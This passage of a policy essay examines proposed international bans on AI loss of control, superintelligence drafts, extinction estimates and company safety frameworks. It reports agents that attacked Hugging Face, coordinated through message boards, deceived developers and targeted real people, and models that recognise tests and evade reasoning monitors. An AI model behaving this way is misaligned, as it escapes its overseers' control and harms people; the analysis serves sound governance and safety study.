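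There is no scale for measuring "50% of the way", and the remaining steps may be much harder. The July agents got that far while nobody was looking for them. Suppose four steps remain. If each has an independent, even chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 6%. If the first step has an even chance but success there makes each of the other three 90% likely, because a system that can deceive its developer once can probably do it again, the chance is 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree about what happened in July can disagree about how likely the remaining steps are.

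Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was published before the summer's incidents. In September, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 a "low" rating for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. The rating is consistent with the incidents, most of which involved other models with weakened safeguards, but it is not independent, because Anthropic was assessing its own product.

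Sceptics can say that these were failures of ordinary computer security. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the test machines from the internet. That would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI now intends to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. But companies can't disconnect the agents they sell to manage email or write software, which are useless without internet access. Researchers also doubt that better security alone will contain more capable agents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

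### Banning self-replication

Nearly all of these systems were running inside a laboratory or a test when they misbehaved. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the July attack, so a ban on releasing dangerous systems would not have applied to it. The EU's rules on reporting incidents may not apply either, according to The Next Web. A red line against loss of control would therefore have to cover systems that companies run internally. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions studied in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* legally requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them.

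The IDAIS scientists proposed a rule that no AI system may copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Self-copying is the step that would do most to make a loss of control irreversible. The rule would also place little burden on developers, since few legitimate products need to copy themselves in secret.

A ban on AI systems copying themselves would still need to define copying. Developers already let agents delegate work to other agents, which often means starting another copy of the same model. A sensible rule would allow this on computers the developer controls and forbid a model to move its own weights (the files that contain what it has learned) anywhere else. A company can watch for such transfers because the weights of a frontier model are very large files. If a model is downloadable, anyone may hold the files, and an agent could start a new copy on a rented server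 without the developer knowing. Only the company that rents out the server might notice. Participants in The Future Society's London session suggested requiring such companies to keep logs and disclose large AI workloads.

The July agents also gained much of the benefit of copying themselves without doing so, in ways that a ban on self-replication would not have covered. OpenAI had launched all 1,200 of them itself. Once they could communicate, they pooled their work, and the agent that started the main message board passed its research to a successor with the same task and a larger budget.

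The London participants discussed a ban on covert coordination, which comes closer to covering the July messages. But as they described it, the ban targets secret codes, and many of those messages were readable to anyone who looked. A rule against any communication the developer has not approved would have covered them. Some participants also warned that a capable model could get around their proposed limits on its access to money and cloud computing by persuading people to obtain them for it. The agent in AISI's test tried to use people in a similar way but failed.

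### Banning unsupervised self-improvement

AI systems already help to build their successors, so a ban on unsupervised self-improvement has to distinguish the help it forbids from ordinary work. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and that it was OpenAI's first public model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Participants in the London session concluded that any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, because improvement is continuous and has already begun.

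"Unsupervised" is no easier to define. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 changes a day to the software that trains the next model, and one engineer approves each of them after 30 seconds. This takes the engineer more than eight hours and gives every change explicit human approval, but the supervision is worth very little. Armies have the same problem with officers who approve lists of targets. The Beijing scientists require human assistance as well as approval, but a company could meet that requirement by having someone start the training run. The London participants expected governments and companies to defend such superficial oversight in the name of national security.

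The session's proposed ban on systems that update their own weights in real time is much clearer, because inspectors with access to the software could check for this. But the ban would not stop a company from keeping every model fixed while it is in use, letting it design a better successor, and replacing it a month later. Applied literally, it would also outlaw a spam filter that learns from each new message.

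Drafters could instead limit the process, for example by requiring a pause between generations of models so that outsiders can test each new model before it helps to build another. This would slow self-improvement enough for people to examine the results, but would not prevent it. Inspectors would need to know when each generation began, but more efficient methods could let a company train a new one with too little computing power to attract attention.

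### Banning systems that nobody can shut down

Almost everyone accepts the idea behind the Global Call's "termination principle", that people must be able to switch off any AI system immediately. India's central bank has similarly proposed that staff at financial firms must be able to override or deactivate an AI model, with a kill switch if necessary.

A regulator could test part of this by ordering a company to stop every copy of a model without warning and timing how long it takes. The test would show whether the off switch works, but not whether anyone would know when to use it, so a red line that requires a switch is of little use unless it also requires monitoring. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July, but it started shutting down the tests on 19 July, 11 days after the agents began the main message board.

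Read literally, the termination principle bans the release of any downloadable model that might escape control, because nobody can switch off copies on thousands of private computers. That ban would be much broader than the principle's wording suggests. Its drafters would have to specify how much evidence of danger is needed before the ban applies.

Even when officials can shut down an AI system and have good reason to, they would hesitate if a hospital or an electricity grid could not operate without it. A rule could require operators of such services to keep a working alternative and practise using it. That would address gradual loss of control better than a shutdown switch does, but it is an ordinary safety regulation and needs no international ban.

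Developers can reduce the need to stop agents by force by giving them a way to abandon a task. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. Changing this behavior did not require a ban.

### Models that behave differently in tests

A ban on dangerous capabilities or tendencies depends on tests that can detect them. Tests can miss rare behaviour even in a model that behaves the same way in tests as in use. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 long tasks, a tester who runs 122 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while customers who run a million tasks will see it about 100 times. A tester would need about 30,000 runs without seeing the behaviour to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

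Repeating a test, however many times, cannot reliably show that a model is safe if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and found the newer model better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. In December the company acknowledged that models can recognise test patterns and adjust their answers to score higher, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*.

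Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. The same article describes OpenAI research in which models that reasoned more about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. AISI does not know how far its agents thought they were in a fictional scenario when they targeted real people. A model that mistakes reality for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid, so test results may overstate the danger as well as understate it.

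Evidence from training and daily use is therefore at least as important as tests. The July agents discussed their rule-breaking quite openly in their written reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct their motives. The London participants wanted to make monitoring this reasoning mandatory, but monitoring works only as long as models keep writing down what guides their actions.

Outsiders need extensive access to judge such evidence. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own team had about 1,300 transcripts and had to rely on AI tools to review most of them, though it considered those tools often unreliable.

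In November OpenAI agreed to admit four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this is still less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Treaty inspectors would have to ask for at least as much access to laboratories in rival states.

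## Human extinction and the case for banning superintelligence

OpenAI was able to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it knew about them. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence fear a system that nobody could stop, because it would be better than people at hacking, planning, persuasion and anything else they might try against it. Their argument goes like this:

1. Companies may soon build AI systems far more capable than people.
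2. Nobody can ensure that such systems will share human aims.
3. A single failure could be final.
4. Competition prevents any one company or country from holding back.
5. States must therefore ban these systems everywhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by their colleagues at MIRI, describes two ways this could happen. An AI system might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival. Or people might die as a side effect of whatever it was trying to do, as frogs die when farmers drain a marsh.

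The argument that superintelligence could arrive soon rests on AI companies' stated goals and on recent progress. MIRI's drafters cite experts whose median forecasts for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. After that, they think, AI systems could improve their successors to well beyond human level within months or a few years.

Competition is the best documented of the premises. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former British minister, describes companies that speed up because their rivals do. He also recalls that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the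 pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to do so.

The argument depends most on the premise that developers can't reliably give a superintelligence human aims. If they could, one attempt would be enough, and the race to build it would decide who became powerful but not whether anyone survived. This is also the hardest premise to establish, and MIRI's drafters write that they "will not fully defend this claim" but offer some general reasons for it. Engineers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line. Training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can adjust these by hand to give it a particular goal or work out from them how it will act in a new situation. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the magazine Persuasion that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks people understand maybe 3% of what happens inside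 AI models. Users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts.

These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but not that better methods will come too late. Some developers, including Anthropic, hope that early AI systems will do much of the safety research. MIRI's drafters concede that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. An AI system capable enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous, and a less capable one may not help.

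Campaigners could instead make the weaker claim that nobody can yet be confident of success. That is much easier to defend, but it supports a ban only until someone can be confident.

### Why campaigners reject slower development

If the argument is right, a ban on use would be pointless, because the danger doesn't depend on what a person orders the system to do. A ban on release would come too late if the system could escape the laboratory. MIRI's drafters add that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control every computer that could run it as well as the few places that could train another. They therefore want a ban that stops development before that point.

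In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti replies that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". On this view, it makes little difference whether an uncontrollable system arrives in 2029 or 2036.

A slowdown reduces the risk if researchers use the extra time to work on controlling superintelligence. Suppose they have a 5% chance each year of finding a reliable way to do so. If superintelligence arrives in three years, they have a 14% chance of being ready, and if it arrives in ten, a 40% chance. These figures are invented, but a slowdown helps whenever the yearly chance is above zero. MIRI's drafters accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a longer halt because five years might not be enough. The advantage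 of a ban over a slowdown is that it can last until the problem is solved, which in the example would take more than 50 years in about 8% of cases.

### What the drafts would prohibit

Campaigners have been drafting treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's draft followed in November 2025, and bills reached the British and American legislatures in September 2026.

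The British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, is essentially the draft that ControlAI wrote. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition, which matches the one in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* almost word for word. The other British provisions described here come from ControlAI's draft. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the American bill on 23 September.

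| | MIRI's draft treaty | British bill | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is AI that | is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the army, government, intelligence services or police | exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
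| Banned | Developing or deploying it; very large training runs; research that advances toward it | Developing it, even recklessly; deploying or operating it; automating AI research | Developing or deploying it; systems with certain "precursor characteristics" |
| Penalties | Sanctions, then other means of disrupting the project | Up to life in prison; company fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" |
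| What would lift the ban | Years of success in solving safety problems, agreement on methods, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project | No provision | Nothing, but a separate pause on advanced AI ends once a new federal department has set rules |
| International aim | A coalition led by the United States and China | Ministers must seek a worldwide ban | US policy would be to seek a worldwide ban |
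| Status | A proposal by researchers | Introduced without government support | Introduced, with long odds |

MIRI's draft follows most closely from the argument because its restrictions would apply to every country and would end if the danger did. Its authors say the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions are open to debate. Under the other two proposals, a future legislature would have to repeal the ban even if scientists agreed they had solved the problem.

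A national ban also leaves competition from other countries in place. Under ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, work done wholly outside Britain would not be an offence, so another country could build the system that Britain had banned. The draft presents the law as a first step toward an international agreement and would require ministers to hold or co-host at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Sobel wants Britain to use its turn as chair of the G20 to pursue such an agreement. The American pause would start before any international agreement, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, object to this, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

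Neither bill is likely to pass. Private members' bills like Sobel's seldom become law, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government has declined to back it, though it is considering narrower measures against risks to national security. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar presented their bill, which will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, welcomed the effort but asked for "a more measured approach". ControlAI has shown a separate American draft to congressional offices in both parties, and Miotti says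 it would ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue.

### Defining something that doesn't exist yet

Opponents object that lawmakers can't ban superintelligence because nobody can define it. When Lord Hunt raised the subject in the House of Lords in January 2026, he was told that people still debate both its definition and whether anyone can build it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A few days later, Lord Tarassenko recommended a five-level scale by Google DeepMind researchers, which runs from the ability of an unskilled person to superhuman ability (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

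Definitions that compare AI with people depend heavily on a few words. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, described a ban on AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably meet that description. By 23 September, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the ban covered AI that "exceeds" humans "across most domains". This is narrower, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a domain, and whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. MIRI's phrase "all cognitive tasks" is too narrow, since it would exclude an AI that was hopeless at one unimportant task.

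ControlAI avoids the comparison and defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier amendment that covered systems able to autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The later bill drops the last condition and does not require the system to be generally intelligent. A narrow hacking program that could disable police communications across the country might qualify, and so might an existing model. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If a model could do the same to British intelligence, a prosecutor could argue that it was a superintelligence under the bill.

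No regulator could safely test whether a system can overpower a government, and proof after the event would come too late. The drafters therefore rely on earlier warning signs, which matter more in practice than the definition of superintelligence. ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. The American bill would ban systems that can help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify their own functions.

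Restricting work on precursor skills adequately answers the objection that a ban needs a perfect definition, but it makes the ban much broader than its name suggests. Anthropic has already said that Mythos 5 without safeguards can help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons, and many models have deceived people in tests. Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who deliberately makes a material improvement in a precursor skill is facilitating superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A security company that trained a model to break into its customers' networks to find weaknesses could commit this offence, and its good intentions would be no defence. Miotti says that the ban is "not about AI in general", but the clause on hacking alone would affect many general-purpose coding models. A developer who improved the skill by accident would be guilty only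 if reckless, but the draft presumes that the improvement created a substantial risk.

The clause against automated AI research has a gap in the other direction. It applies only if no person specified or approved the AI system's objectives and methods before each important stage, so here too an engineer's hasty approval would be enough to comply.

### Computing power as a substitute

MIRI's draft agreement limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, which inspectors can count. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training a similar model the same way would be illegal.

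Such a limit is enforceable because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. Under the draft treaty, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and allow groups larger than 16 H100s (a common AI chip), or their equivalent, only in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half that speed, they would need about four years to reach the upper limit. But they could pass the lower limit in two weeks without an inspector noticing.

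The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. MIRI's drafters admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they set the limit low for that reason. The limit also becomes less strict as training methods improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, which 16 chips could perform in under eight weeks. Some improvements come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

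They would restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Even imperfect restrictions would delay progress. If the operations needed fell by a third each year instead of two thirds, the same 27-fold reduction would take about eight years instead of three. But the limit would still fail unless states kept lowering it, and eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Miotti also warns that superintelligence might become too cheap to monitor within a few years. That is a good reason to act quickly, but also a reason to doubt any promise that a ban can be permanent.

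A limit on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist. MIRI's drafters planned to let people keep using these models, and thought their agreement would probably have been sufficient in 2025. They added that if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or do a substantial part of AI research by itself, states would need more invasive controls on its everyday use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached the company's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so a treaty negotiated now might need those controls from the start.

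### What the extinction estimates can support

MIRI's drafters write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they argue that this alone would justify a halt. They cite a survey of researchers, Wikipedia's list of estimates, and ControlAI's collection of quotations. The last two are poor evidence of what experts in general think, because people with alarming views are more likely to be quoted.

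In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome of AI surpassing humans at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament debated the risks for months and tried to persuade each other, but they still disagreed widely at the end.

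| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI before 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, same tournament | Extinction caused by AI before 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% (median) |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |

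The highest figures, from Bengio and Amodei, describe catastrophes that many people might survive, rather than extinction. MIRI's drafters switch from a 10% chance of extinction to a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" in their conclusion.

The answers also depend on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers how likely it is that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely it is that people's inability to control AI will cause the same outcomes, and the median was 10%. But loss of control is only one way that AI advances could cause these outcomes, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Respondents who had thought through their probabilities would not answer like this.

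The danger is still not negligible, since even the lowest estimate in the table amounts to 30 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. MIRI's drafters are right that governments regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent far less likely accidents with far fewer victims. But the estimates for AI rest on personal judgement, and people who are good at building AI may not be good at predicting its effects.

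More importantly, the surveys didn't include a question about how much a ban would lower the risk compared with strict licensing, which lawmakers need to know. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might still oppose a ban because they believe it would drive the work into secret military projects. The estimates are a good reason for governments to take the risk of extinction seriously, but they cannot show that a ban is the best response.

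### The cost of waiting

Estimates of extinction risk help to show how long a ban would be worthwhile. MIRI's drafters admit that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities, which might include medicine far better than today's. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay means 30 million more deaths. If building superintelligence now has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected death toll is 800 million. Removing the whole risk would then justify up to 27 years of delay, and halving it would justify about 13. At the forecasters' 0.38%, removing the whole risk would justify a delay of only one year.

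This crude calculation counts only people alive today, and anyone who also values future generations would accept a much longer ban. It probably also overstates the harm of waiting, because the drafters would allow existing models, self-driving cars and other specialised AI, and some medical progress would come without superintelligence. Casar similarly says that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Still, people who agree about the danger could reasonably disagree about a ban of several decades.

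### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject an earlier step in the argument. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because companies, laws and habits had to change first. They expect AI to take decades too, especially in dangerous settings, where organisations are slow to trust a new system.

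Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A brilliant system can do little without money, machines and permission to act, and people can withhold these, monitor what it does, and keep critical equipment out of its reach. On this view, control doesn't depend on giving the system the right aims in advance, and no single failure has to be final. They would rather make society resilient, with better computer security and many independent defences. They think restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations would make society more fragile.

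The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The agents broke in without waiting for anyone to adopt them or grant them access, and a system that takes what it needs isn't limited by how quickly hospitals and banks buy software. But those agents ran on computers that OpenAI provided and could switch off, and better security would have prevented the attack, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. The underlying disagreement is about whether a far more capable system would still depend on people for its computers, money and electricity, and no incident so far has settled this.

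In response to the proposal for better defences, MIRI's drafters argue that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, are much cheaper than any protection against them. This is plausible, but it is stronger evidence that superintelligence could cause a great disaster than that it would kill everyone.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm, since nobody would be close to building it. But the drafts' limits on chips, research and precursor skills would do a great deal of harm, because they would restrict ordinary AI that people could have used safely. Opponents therefore have a stronger case against the breadth of the drafts than against the principle of the ban.

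### Who would enforce it

MIRI's proposal would put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and keep it small so that it could change the rules quickly. Countries that refused to join could not own or operate AI chips capable of contributing to superintelligence. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, would thus have great influence over the AI industries of other countries.

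National enforcement could concentrate power too. Under ControlAI's draft, a British home secretary who reasonably believed that a company's activity was likely to break the law and contribute to superintelligence could order the company to stop it. The draft sets no time limit on such orders. The American bill would create a cabinet department to approve advanced AI systems, and the president would choose its head. Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A president who believes that could use the department to hold back critics' companies and favour his own project.

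The drafters answer that the alternative is worse because, without a ban, they expect between one and ten people to control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. Here they assume that somebody can control it, which they deny in the rest of their argument. The answer works better as a fallback to the argument that everyone may die if control is impossible, since a tiny group may rule even if control is possible. The drafters also propose narrow powers, shared control and transparency, which would reduce the danger of abuse but would be hard to enforce against the two strongest members.

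The most serious enforcement problem is a country that refuses to stop. The drafters would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but allow states to go further to disrupt a project. They write that if a country outside the agreement created even one superintelligence, the danger would be comparable to a "mass thermonuclear exchange", and that states must treat it accordingly. Leaders who took this literally might attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country based on an intelligence report. The treaty would then have increased the risk of nuclear war to prevent a catastrophe that might never have happened. The drafters include a process for resolving disputes before any attack, but it would have to work between governments that suspect each other of hiding a project that could end the world.

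## How AI companies, laws and official reports classify the same dangers

Campaigners single out dangers that they want states to prohibit, while AI companies, legislators and government advisers classify many of the same dangers, usually to decide which ones call for tests, safeguards or reports. Every major list includes biological weapons, but almost none includes autonomous weapons. When lawmakers ban a use of AI outright, it is usually one that would violate people's rights but not kill large numbers of people.

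### What the companies track

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert design an unprecedented pathogen. OpenAI keeps five other abilities under study, including self-replication and help with nuclear weapons.

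Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. None concerns cyberattacks, although Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. This is possibly because Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deals with other risks under separate policies, so it may still address dangers missing from this list.

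Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined risks of automated AI research and misaligned models. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds for two of these areas. One applies to models stealthy enough that the company can't rule out that they would undermine human control. Meta's 2025 framework covered only chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, including large-scale fraud.

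These lists mostly contain dangers that people already expected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores predate the 2026 revisions.

### Why surveillance and unemployment are missing

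Meta published criteria for deciding which dangers belonged in its framework. The outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI drew on these criteria, replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", and added that the danger must be measurable. Its five criteria are:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
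2. **Measurable.** Tests can closely track the capability that creates the danger.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same outcome on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

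An engineered pandemic meets all five criteria if AI helps people make a pathogen they could not otherwise have made. Cyberattacks only just qualify as severe. Halstead and Righetti's worst plausible version of NotPetya would do $100 billion of damage, which is below OpenAI's threshold, though a long blackout might exceed it. OpenAI also worries that a model skilled at hacking could break through the company's controls, which would make every other danger harder to manage.

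Mass surveillance could count as a net new risk because AI makes it much cheaper. But OpenAI measures severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses, and people who are afraid to criticise their government may suffer none of these. A later government could also, in principle, switch the surveillance system off, though a regime that watches all its opponents may never be replaced.

Unemployment could easily be severe by OpenAI's definition. If AI eliminated 10 million jobs that paid $40,000 a year, workers would lose $400 billion in wages annually. But unemployment fails the last criterion, because the losses would build up over time and governments could remedy them.

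The criteria are sensible for a company deciding what to test before releasing a model, but they don't rank dangers by importance. A danger that nobody can measure yet may be as large as one with a good test. OpenAI leaves self-replication off its main list because it hasn't worked out well enough how the harm would happen, but the scientists in Beijing made self-replication their first red line.

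### What would make a company stop

OpenAI's rule for Critical models comes closest to a red line. The company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had to apply this rule in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It began to release Astra on 3 September.

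The episode suggests that a voluntary threshold can slow a company down, although the attack on Hugging Face also contributed to the pause. The pause lasted only weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It now commits to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause, and Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

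Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Campaigners make the same argument for an international rule. Anthropic wants outside bodies to oversee all frontier developers and require each one to make a strong case that its systems are safe. A developer that made the case could go ahead, so this is closer to licensing than to a ban.

Google DeepMind doesn't name any capability that would automatically halt development. To continue developing a model that has crossed a threshold, the company mainly has to protect it adequately against theft. Before releasing the model, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider whether rivals already offer a similar model with weaker safeguards, since its own would then add little danger.

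OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce this publicly, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 50%, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 51%. Only the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself, could prevent such a drop. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure their risks against each other's.

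Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of its catastrophic scenarios if the company could not reduce the risk. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. They also scored the companies' written promises. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company may behave better or worse than it has promised.

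### The split over persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a catastrophic danger. The highest threshold was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interest. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category, saying that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing and wanted OpenAI to at least keep studying persuasion within the framework. According to Fortune (2025), safety experts were divided about the revised framework as a whole, though some praised its clearer categories and attention to self-replication.

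Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said it had developed new tests for this, some with human participants. In 2026, it still called the threshold exploratory.

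The two companies agree more than their lists suggest. Google DeepMind also thinks that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. For these reasons, it doesn't demand very costly security for models capable of manipulation, while OpenAI's criteria exclude slow, remediable harms from its list altogether. The persuasion experiments described earlier partly support both companies, because AI had a large immediate effect on opinions but most of it faded within months.

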